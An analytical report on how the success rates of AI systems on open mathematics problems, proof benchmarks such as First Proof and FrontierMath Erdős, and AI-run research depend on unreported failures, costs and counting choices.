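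The same paper also has a list of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A language model translated them into Lean. To check each translation, the system had to prove the first few terms of the sequence before it attempted the conjecture. The system proved 44 conjectures, or 9 percent, counting only those that a manual review found to be correctly stated and previously unproved.

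Looser counting may explain part of the gap between this result and GPT-5.5's later score of 26 percent. Adamczewski ran the later test and writes in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a message to an online group, that he reused the Lean statements unchanged, so some may not express the intended conjecture. He thinks most are probably fine.

### Problems with unpublished solutions

An AI system may fail on an open problem because nobody could solve it with present methods. The First Proof project avoids this by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so each problem has a proof that no model can have seen. Eleven mathematicians, including Martin Hairer and Lauren Williams, started the project. They wrote in *First Proof* (2026) that it was unclear how well AI systems could answer research questions "on their own, without an expert in the loop".

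The organizers of the first round released ten problems on February 5, 2026, and their own solutions on February 13, according to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*. Anyone could try the problems in between. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct and that Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to get six, although experts disagreed about one of the six. Each system solved several problems that the other could not, so together they solved at least eight if the disputed proof counts.

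*First Proof Second Batch* (2026) acknowledges that the organizers enforced no rules for how people used the problems and did not grade the answers. A team's own mathematicians could suggest an approach, ask the model to repair a step they doubted, or choose the best of several answers. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much of a proof was due to the model and how much to its users. Entry was also voluntary, so a company whose system had solved nothing could have kept quiet. Even a fixed list can suffer from selective reporting if the entrants decide whether to publish their results.

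In the second round, from March to June 2026, the organizers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems. Thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 answers, with two or three assigned to each. The review was double-blind, so the referees did not know which system had written a proof. An answer passed if the verdict was "essentially flawless" or "requires minor revisions".

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that four systems scored six, five, five and one on ten problems, with the one missing answer counted as a failure. A summary could give the success rate as 43 percent (17 passes in 40 tries), 60 percent (the best system) or 70 percent (the seven problems that at least one system solved).

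Expert grading lets First Proof use problems that would be hard to state in Lean, but it's slow and partly subjective. The referees also considered a proof's novelty, exposition and citation accuracy, so a mathematically sound answer could lose marks. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the referees' reports to test automatic proof checkers. It left out one system with many errors per proof and kept only the answers on which the referees agreed, which left 19 of the roughly 30 answers from the other three systems.

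Each new system also needs a new round of grading. *Continual Graph Memory* describes a later system, Ansatz, that passed all ten second-round problems with web search turned off. The paper used its own grading criterion, which counted a partial solution to one problem as a pass. Only a referee could decide whether Ansatz passed nine or ten under the official criterion.

In the third round, released on October 14, an incorrect proof could receive a negative score, while a blank page or an openly partial result received zero. This scoring gave systems a reason to withhold doubtful proofs. According to *From Solvers to Research*, ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The combined success rate was 46 percent, close to the previous round's 43 percent. The similarity means little because both the problems and the scoring had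 changed, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds.

Ten problems are also too few to distinguish systems with similar success rates. A system that solves 70 percent of problems of this kind would get nine or more out of ten about 15 percent of the time, so ProofCouncil's lead over GPT-6 Astra could be luck.

High scores in First Proof don't predict similar success on open problems. Each problem in the third round had a solution of at most twelve pages, which a mathematician had already found during other work. A problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades may have no solution that short.

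### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős, which the research organization Epoch AI released on September 1, 2026, tests AI models on open problems. Bloom tried to choose the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems that were open on his website in August, and included only those whose solution by a person would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber before then, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

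The list has 68 conjectures but only 65 numbered problems. One problem is to find the fewest colors needed to color the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same color. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture. Another problem has two parts that count as separate conjectures.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at every conjecture, for a total of 340 attempts, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures. It disproved number 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved number 126 in 16 hours for $247. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

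A model that can solve 3 percent of conjectures like these would still score zero out of 68 about one time in eight, so the difference between two solutions and none is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better in general. The evidence that it is better on the two conjectures it solved is stronger, because it solved them again every time the researchers repeated the attempt.

The budget was not quite equal because the researchers underestimated GPT-6 Astra's prices. OpenAI had not yet published them, so the researchers metered its spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The actual prices were about twice as high, and the attempts that hit the $300 limit had used between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every cost and excluded a third solution, a disproof of problem number 1, because it had cost $405. With that solution, the score would have been 4 percent.

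This correction can't show what the model would have done under the intended limit. When the model had spent $300 at actual prices, its budget tool still showed about $140 left, and it may have paced its work to that balance.

The scores also combine two abilities, finding an argument and writing it in Lean. The second task can be far larger than the first. When an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, the prose proof was 18 pages long, while the formal version that others produced later ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that length came from one deep theorem that the paper could cite but that nobody had yet formalized. A model that found such an argument in FrontierMath Erdős would probably run out of money before it finished the Lean proof, and the benchmark would record the same failure as for a model that found no argument at all.

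The agents had no internet access. They could search 476,000 mathematics papers, but none dated after 2022, which might have hurt their performance on problems with recent partial results. On the OEIS conjectures, however, access to these papers made no difference to accuracy.

### One model's results counted in different ways

The two researchers also ran GPT-6 Astra on the same conjectures many more times, with larger budgets and different versions of the agent. They don't count these attempts as part of the benchmark, but they published the outcomes, so readers can calculate several success rates for the same model on the same list.

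| Conjecture | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | Unresolved | 0 of 172 | – |

These figures include the benchmark run. The seven remaining conjectures had fewer than two completed attempts each, and none of those succeeded.

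GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, for a problem rate of 7.4 percent. It succeeded in 14 of the 192 attempts in the table, for an attempt rate of 7.3 percent. The two rates are close only by coincidence. If the researchers had run 100 more attempts at number 74 and the model had solved it every time, the attempt rate would have risen to 39 percent. If they had instead made those attempts on the 56 unresolved conjectures and the model had solved none, it would have fallen to 4.8 percent. The problem rate would have stayed at 7.4 percent in both cases.

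The attempt rate gives extra weight to number 74, which had six attempts, while most conjectures had about three. Adding up the success rates of the individual conjectures gives a better estimate of how many GPT-6 Astra would solve with one attempt at each. The sum is 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.33, or about 3.2 of the 68 conjectures (4.7 percent). This is close to the result of the benchmark run, in which the model found two solutions within the budget and a third above it.

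The success rate per attempt, taken alone, would also lead a reader to badly overestimate the value of trying again. The 61 conjectures in the table averaged about three attempts each. If every attempt had a 7.3 percent chance of success, about 13 conjectures should have been solved. Only five were, because ten of the 14 successes were solutions to the two conjectures that were easiest for this model.

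Three failed attempts do not show that the model cannot solve a conjecture. The model solved conjectures 548 and 571 in one of three attempts each. If its chance of solving such a conjecture is one in three on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. Some of the 56 unresolved conjectures may have similar odds, so further attempts could raise the problem rate.

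The costs vary even more than the rates:

| Way of counting | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average successful attempt | $4,566 / 14 | $326 |
| Per conjecture resolved in the benchmark run | $20,000 / 2 | $10,000 |
| Per successful attempt, with all spending included | $220,000 / 14 | $15,700 |
| Per conjecture resolved, with all spending included | $220,000 / 5 | $44,000 |

The 14 successful attempts account for only about 2 percent of the $220,000. A company that counted only its successful runs could truthfully report a cost of a few hundred dollars per solution, although finding the solutions had cost nearly 50 times as much.

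The $10,000 figure is based on the benchmark's total of $20,000, which is roughly what 68 attempts would cost at $300 each. At the prices OpenAI later charged, the run's actual usage comes to about $37,000, or about $12,000 for each of the three solutions it produced, including the one that went over budget.

The $44,000 is also not a reliable estimate of what the next theorem will cost. The researchers spent much of the money on exploratory attempts while they were still varying the settings, and some on conjectures that the model had already resolved. The next solution could easily cost more, because the model has already failed at least once, and usually several times, on each remaining conjecture. It could also cost much less with a better model.

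The most useful number depends on the decision. A mathematician with $300 and one hard conjecture of this type would want the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is around 3 to 5 percent on this evidence. A foundation trying to get as many theorems as possible from the whole list would want the cost per conjecture resolved and how quickly that cost rises. Neither could work out these figures from the statement that GPT-6 Astra solved five of Bloom's 68 conjectures, or from a list of the five proofs.

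Some of the successes appear to repeat the same argument. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of number 74 contained three distinct arguments, that the four proofs of number 126 also contained three, and that the two disproofs of number 1 were essentially the same. On that count, the 14 successes amount to nine different arguments.

Some of the theorems are more interesting than others. Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, ..., 2^(n−1). Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra showed that for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest number is less than that fraction of 2^n.

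A success rate counts all solved problems the same, regardless of how difficult their proofs are. Number 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, had been open since 1962. It gives the number of connections a network needs before it must contain every possible tree of a given size. Its proof is surprisingly short. The proof of number 571 is much harder, and Bloom expects mathematicians to need some time to understand how it relates to earlier work.

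### Comparing the tests

The most recent results are not always the highest, because the lists became harder as well as the models better.

| List | System | Who or what checked the answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 Erdős problems marked open | Aletheia, December 2025 | AI verifier, then mathematicians | 13 (1.9%) |
| 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | AlphaProof Nexus, published May 2026 | Lean, then experts | 9 (2.5%) |
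| 492 OEIS conjectures | AlphaProof Nexus, published May 2026 | Lean, then a manual review | 44 (9%) |
| First Proof, second round | Best of four systems, March–June 2026 | Referees | 6 of 10 |
| First Proof, third round | ProofCouncil, October 2026 | Referees | 9 of 10 |
| 68 selected Erdős conjectures | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Lean | 2 (3%) |

GPT-6 Astra had only a slightly higher success rate on Erdős problems than AlphaProof Nexus had a few months earlier, but it was given the problems that Bloom considered the hardest left. AlphaProof Nexus worked on whatever statements volunteers had formalized, including easier variants. GPT-6 Astra's own success rate also varied widely between lists. It solved 3 percent of its Erdős problems and seven of the ten problems in the third round of First Proof, within about six weeks of each other.

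Some of these figures are already out of date as measures of what AI can do. The Aletheia result is for a model from December 2025, and AI has since helped to resolve many more of the problems on Bloom's website, including famous ones. On the OEIS list, GPT-5.5 has solved nearly three times the share that AlphaProof Nexus did. GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, but by October 29 Epoch AI listed 17 as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release that month, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) traces to about 4,000 attempted problems.

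Those 17 conjectures are 25 percent of the list, but the increase from 3 to 25 percent does not measure progress under equal conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored 3 percent with one attempt per conjecture and a $300 limit. The 25 percent includes every published solution, regardless of cost or number of attempts. A direct comparison would require running a newer model under the same rules as GPT-6 Astra.

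Even that comparison will become harder, because published solutions will end up in the training data of later models. Adamczewski and Bloom propose comparing models only on conjectures that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. If that rule excluded all 17, 51 conjectures would remain, and GPT-6 Astra would score zero because it has solved none of them.

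## What OpenAI disclosed about its attempted problems

Many of the 17 solved conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős came from one OpenAI release in October 2026. OpenAI chose the problems it gave its model, so outsiders can calculate that release's success rate only from what the company says about its failures. It had said nothing about them in August, but gave a rough total in October.

### Ten results and no denominator

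At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. One result was that non-sofic groups exist, answering a central question in group theory. Another was a new upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. An internal version of GPT-6 Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result.

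The Lean proofs strongly support the ten existence claims, but the announcement doesn't give the number of problems the model tried. The word "selection" suggests that OpenAI may have left out some successes as well as the failures.

*Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six months before the August list, covers all ten problems from the first round of First Proof, although for some of them OpenAI showed the best of a few attempts. Those ten problems were public, so readers would have noticed if one was missing, but nobody outside the company could notice a gap in the August list.

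After the August announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked in a blog post that there was no news of how many problems OpenAI had spent money on without solving them. Later that month, a San Francisco rumor that the team "tried something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions" appeared on the blog of the number theorist Frank Calegari. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the rumor on Mathstodon and calculated a success rate of about 2 percent.

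If the rumor of 500 attempts is right, the theorems cost much more than the announcement suggests. OpenAI wrote that the tokens (the small pieces of text that companies charge for) needed to solve "these problems" would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. This could mean $2,000 for all ten problems, but Willison took it as an upper limit for each one. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, 500 attempts would have cost about $100,000 on the first reading, or $10,000 per theorem, and up to $1 million on the second, or $100,000 per theorem. GPT-6 Astra's own prices turned out to be about twice GPT-5.6 Sol's, which would double these figures.

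### Navier–Stokes and the 45 percent figure

On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a stronger internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. A singularity is a point where smooth fluid motion breaks down. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

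This time OpenAI described the problems it had tried. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it had set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems "and a few other high-impact problems". Six of the seven Millennium Prize problems were open at the time, so the announcement reported a solution to one of the six. That is a somewhat smaller share of the whole list, but the exact share can't be calculated without knowing how many other problems were included.

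This rate is hardly comparable to those in earlier tests, because OpenAI's attempts were much larger. OpenAI used 10,000 agents, which took 88 hours to find the proof. Binder estimated that the work cost $2.7 million, about 9,000 times the $300 that Adamczewski and Bloom allowed for each attempt in FrontierMath Erdős.

The timing of OpenAI's effort may also have improved its odds of success. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge for almost a year, with a lot of help from OpenAI and Anthropic models. In a statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster wrote that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its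 first prompt after information about their work reached the company. He was told that the model did not look up user data. Even a rumor of a solution is useful, because it suggests that current methods can solve at least one of the problems on the list. Someone who picks famous problems without such a hint should expect to solve fewer of them.

Another September announcement concerned more than 100 open problems. Leech and colleagues contrast a 45 percent success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement with the much lower rate in October, but they don't give the denominator, which does not seem to be public. If the 45 percent refers to the 100 or so September problems, the model either tried about 100 and solved about 45, or tried about 220 and solved about 100. The figure could also be a share of attempts rather than problems, or a share of a shortlist from which OpenAI had removed the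 problems that looked hopeless. Without the denominator, the drop from 45 percent can't show that the model got worse or that the problems got harder.

### The October release

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which its catalogue groups into 372 families. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

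Dividing the number of families by the number of problems gives a success rate of about 9 percent, but not every family fully solves a problem. According to Leech and colleagues, 63 percent do, and another 27 percent solve special cases. The remaining 10 percent presumably make a smaller advance, such as improving a known bound.

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
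| Any family of results | 372 / 4,000 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 / 4,000 | 8.4% |
| A full solution only | 234 / 4,000 | 5.9% |

The strictest count, which includes only complete solutions, leaves out some of the best work. The Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in October, implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that it has none with real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a narrowing sliver of that region. The strictest count would treat this as a failure to solve the Riemann hypothesis, but Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the 7/8 result would win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

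That result should probably be left out of the 9 percent for a different reason. Leech and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, it did not come from the standard procedure, and they infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. A rate for the standard procedure should include only results from that procedure, although one exception hardly changes a rate based on 372 families.

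The three-hour average covers only successful attempts. If failed attempts took equally long, the whole effort used about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per family and 51 per full solution. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours cost $100 to $1,000, which would put the cost per family at about $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included. The cost could be higher if failed attempts ran longer than successful ones, as they did with AlphaProof Nexus, or lower if the model stopped early on problems where it found no initial approach.

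An outside list gives a partial check on the success rate. Leech and colleagues found that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics. OpenAI's model therefore had results on at least 18 percent of the listed problems it tried, a lower bound like the one from Binder's ranking and about twice the model's overall rate. If it tried all 500 and each of the 90 belongs to a different family, the other 3,500 problems produced 282 families, a rate of 8 percent.

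Surprisingly, the model did better on the famous problems. They may have more literature to build on, OpenAI may have used more computing power on them, or a partial result may be easier to find for a broad, famous question than for a narrow one. Choosing between these explanations would require the same information about the failures as about the successes.

### Why families and posed problems may not match

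OpenAI gave the model 4,000 questions and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) explains that a group can include a main finding, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a true success rate only if each group answers exactly one question.

Some families answer several questions that mathematicians would list separately. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, describes family 102 as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how hard it is to approximate solutions to certain problems. The same family contains direct proofs that several well-known problems are hard to approximate, including Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many connections as possible run between the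 groups. If OpenAI posed these as separate problems, the model solved several of them, but they count as only one family. Family 165 also covers two formulas, Harary–Hill and Zarankiewicz, for the number of crossings needed to draw certain networks.

The release could also have gained a family from a problem the model did not solve, for example if OpenAI posed the Riemann hypothesis and got back the result about 7/8. Or the model could have proved something useful that nobody had asked about.

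These differences could change the rate considerably. If each of the 722 papers answered a different posed problem, the model would have solved 18 percent of the 4,000. If three quarters of the families each answered one posed problem and the rest answered none, the rate would be 7 percent.

Whether a result counts as a full solution can also depend on the problem's wording. Family 158 proves that five colors are not enough in the plane-coloring problem from FrontierMath Erdős. This fully settles one of the benchmark's three conjectures about the problem, but only partly answers the question of how many colors are needed, because the smallest sufficient number could still be 6 or 7.

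### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem.

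By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Together with the withdrawals, these account for about 2 percent of the papers. That figure includes only mistakes found in the first four days, when few people could have read more than a handful of the papers closely, so it is not an error rate.

Some of the papers depend on one another, so a mistake in one can invalidate others. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. This proof relies on results from two other papers in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all three were correct, as the proof requires, would be about 86 percent.

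Formal proofs remove most of this risk where they exist. Leech and colleagues report that 42 percent of the results had a complete Lean proof. That is about 300 papers if the percentage refers to the 719 left after the withdrawals. According to the notes accompanying the release, "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Even for the formalized results, nobody had yet confirmed that all the Lean statements matched the original problems. This is easier to check for some theorems, such as the result about the zeta function. Its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little room for mistranslation. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the Lean check.

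Errors would have to be common to change the headline rate much. Removing three families would lower it only from 9.3 to 9.2 percent. If 58 percent of families have no formal proof and a tenth of those turn out to be wrong, the rate would still be about 8.8 percent. Counting or excluding partial results changes the rate by more than that.

On October 24, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) published *oai-math-revised*, a guest post on Tao's blog inviting students, professors and enthusiasts to help improve the papers. They said the papers could be hard to understand and could have incomplete citations, and they asked for volunteers to review papers in particular fields. Better citations could also affect the count if they reveal that somebody had already solved a problem.

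### What outsiders can check about the prompts

OpenAI also claimed that the model had needed little help. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, while Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) has "almost all". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected that outsiders can't check such claims without access to the model.

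Sutherland's objection is about how much the model did by itself and how reliably it could do it again. It doesn't affect the theorems, which anyone can check. A single prompt can be one sentence stating the problem or ten pages of advice from a specialist. A result can also come from a single prompt to a single agent even if the company sent the same prompt to 20 agents and 19 of them failed.

The 4,000 is the number of problems, not attempts, so the success rate per attempt depends on how many times the model tried each problem. If it tried each problem once, the rate per attempt was about 9 percent, the same as the rate per problem, but it could be under 1 percent if the model tried each problem ten times.

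OpenAI's announcement mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning, all for proofs, so none describes a problem that the model failed to solve. Leech and colleagues object to calling these summaries "reasoning traces" because they are compressed accounts of the work, not the reasoning itself. Leech and colleagues also say that ten of the proofs come with the prompts used, but the announcement doesn't mention prompts. OpenAI therefore published prompts for at most ten proofs, a small fraction of the release.

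OpenAI describes its information about the other problems as "statistics about the number of attempted problems". A list of the problems would be more useful, because mathematicians could judge how hard the unsolved ones were and another company could try its own model on them.

OpenAI presented the extra information as a step toward openness. It drew on recommendations from an independent advisory group of mathematicians, but rejected the group's request to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The company argued that such tests help it develop better tools for scientists, and said it was working to release the model responsibly. If researchers get access to the model, they can run single prompts on problems they choose and count the failures themselves. To reproduce OpenAI's results, they would still need to know which version and settings it used.

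### Anthropic and Google

Google gave fuller counts than OpenAI for some of its work. In research papers, its researchers reported the outcomes for all 700 Erdős problems that Aletheia tried and all 353 formal statements given to AlphaProof Nexus. Outsiders had compiled both lists, so readers can look up the problems that the systems failed to solve. The counts don't include other problems that Google's systems may have attempted.

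Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic has also reported advances in mathematics, but the company doesn't seem to have published a comparable count of attempted problems. It was more open about the cost of its search for weaknesses in cryptography in the summer of 2026. Willison reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for the search and quotes a prompt telling the model not to look for "low hanging fruit". A total cost can include failed attempts, while OpenAI's average of three hours per result does not. But readers can't calculate a success rate from the total without knowing how many cryptographic systems the model examined and how many times it tried each one.

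## Unreported failures in machine learning and AI-run science

A formal proof is equally valid whether its author tried once or a thousand times, but for most machine learning results the number of attempts matters. These results typically claim that a new method scores higher than an old one on some test, and a method can score higher for several reasons without being better.

### How a failure disappears from a comparison

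A trained model's score depends partly on chance, such as the random numbers that training starts from, and partly on settings that the researchers choose. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as the old one, and the settings make no real difference. A team runs the old method once and the new one 20 times, then accurately reports the old method's score and the new method's best score but omits the other 19 runs. Each of the 21 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the new method wins 20 times out of 21, or about 95 percent of the time. If the scores follow a bell curve, its average lead is about 1.9 standard deviations.

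Companies can also leave the results of whole models unreported. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The ranking's rules let companies withhold scores they didn't like. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the paper's analysis.

A team can also compare its own method with a poorly performing one, called a weak baseline. If its own method loses even to that, the team will probably not write about it.

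### Machine learning for fluid equations

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed and pressure of a fluid change in space and time. Standard programs solve them approximately, and many researchers have tried to get the answers faster with trained neural networks. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim looked for every paper up to April 2023 that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard program on equations related to fluids. They found 82 papers. The network was faster in 76, slower in four, and had mixed results in two.

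They then used two rules to check whether the 76 wins were based on fair comparisons. The first is to compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard program can run much faster on a coarser grid, but its answer is less accurate, so without this rule the program could appear many times faster than itself. The second rule is to use an efficient standard method, because some are orders of magnitude slower than others.

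Sixty of the 76 papers (79 percent) broke at least one rule. Two more were doubtful, and the remaining 14 tended to report smaller improvements. McGreivy and Hakim graded the papers themselves, but gave them the benefit of the doubt when unsure.

They also repeated the comparisons from ten papers using stronger standard programs, and in seven the standard program outperformed the machine-learning method. One network had been 24 times faster than the program it was originally compared with, but was ten times slower than the stronger one. In another case, a thousandfold speedup shrank to sevenfold. Most of the ten were widely cited papers on simpler equations, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field.

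To look for missing negative results, McGreivy and Hakim took a random sample of papers on solving such equations with machine learning. Of the 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

Their most inventive test used physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of solver generally known among researchers to be slower than standard programs at this job. In a random sample of 60 papers about these networks, only seven reported the speed comparison, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers in which a network outperformed the standard program, 61 reported this in the abstract. This contrast is somewhat unfair, because only papers that compared speeds could be among the 76. Even without a comparison group, though, it is striking that 53 of the 60 papers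 left out a known disadvantage.

The search ended in 2023 and covered one family of equations, so the 79 percent may not describe other fields or current practice. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* looked at models that diagnose neurological conditions. It started from the observation that reported accuracy is higher for models tested on small samples than for models tested on large ones, although more data should make a model better or at least no worse. Publication bias can produce this pattern, because scores from small samples vary more and the ones that are high by chance get published. Overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its data, can also produce it.

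### Workshops for disappointing results

Some machine learning researchers have created venues for reporting failures. The best-known is a workshop series called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which began at the NeurIPS conference in 2020. It invites papers about ideas that were expected to work but didn't, and encourages authors to find out why. Natural language processing researchers started a similar series, Insights from Negative Results in NLP, the same year.

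Both series lasted for several years, longer than *Rejecta Mathematica*, which published two issues, but they have stayed small. The 2025 edition of "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", held at the ICLR conference, considered 43 papers, while the main conference received more than 11,000. A workshop paper also counts for less in a researcher's career than a main conference paper. Workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 came closer to Registered Reports by reviewing proposals before researchers had run the experiments, but they don't seem to have become a regular event.

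These workshops can't provide a count of all attempts, because they also select which papers to accept. They favor failures with a lesson, and a method that failed for no apparent reason is hardly more welcome there than at the main conference.

### AI-written papers under peer review

The 2025 workshop also received three papers written by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that devises a study, runs the experiments and writes the paper. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), all three went through double-blind review, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. That paper reported a negative result, in keeping with the workshop's theme, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

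Sakana's staff submitted the three papers they considered best from a larger number, which the summary by Kirgis and colleagues doesn't give. The success rate of one in three therefore applies only to the papers submitted. If the system had written six papers, the rate for all of them could be as low as one in six, and if it had written 60, as low as one in 60.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can cheaply generate papers, submit many of them, and announce only the acceptances. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, ten submissions give a 65 percent chance of at least one. Inconsistent reviewing also helps the developer. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, and the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

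A series of runs announced in advance would be more informative, provided that the researchers stick to the plan. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five runs of a system that chose its own questions. The researchers froze the system after a pilot, but later departed from their plan by adding a run whose result they had already seen and ending the series one run early. They disclosed these changes, so readers can allow for them. Without the disclosure, the series would have looked like a complete record.

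In that study, two other AI models reviewed the finished papers without seeing the code, data or records. *Into the Unknown* (2026) warns that a paper can read as sound even if nobody ran the experiments as described. A reviewer who sees only the paper may be unable to detect this.

### AI-run research with a known denominator

Early reports of AI in science were mostly collections of successes. OpenAI wrote that its GPT-5 case studies were "not a systematic sample". Since then, several organizations have published results for whole sets of tasks. The meaning of a success rate still depends on who picked the tasks and who decided which attempts succeeded.

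**Everyday research at OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the study's estimate that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

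The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports results as shares of the tasks that researchers delegated to agents. A researcher who expects an agent to fail may never give it the task, so that task isn't counted. But researchers who come to trust the agents may give them harder work, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks, as it does with lists of open problems. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A different mix could therefore raise or lower the overall rate a good deal without any change in the agents.

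The way human help is counted can also change the reported failure rate. The page description of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) turns the 25 percent into a failure rate of 75 percent, but an agent that needed help with a task may still have finished it. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had required human intervention, according to The Rundown AI.

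The other choice is how to treat unclear cases, which the September charts left out. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are unclear. The success rate is 57 percent if the unclear ones are dropped and 40 percent if they count as failures.

**Calculations in theoretical physics.** For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for unpublished problems whose answers were easy to check and hard to guess, and received 50. Many were variations on a calculation from the contributor's recent work, the kind a world expert could typically finish in a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five agents got 21.

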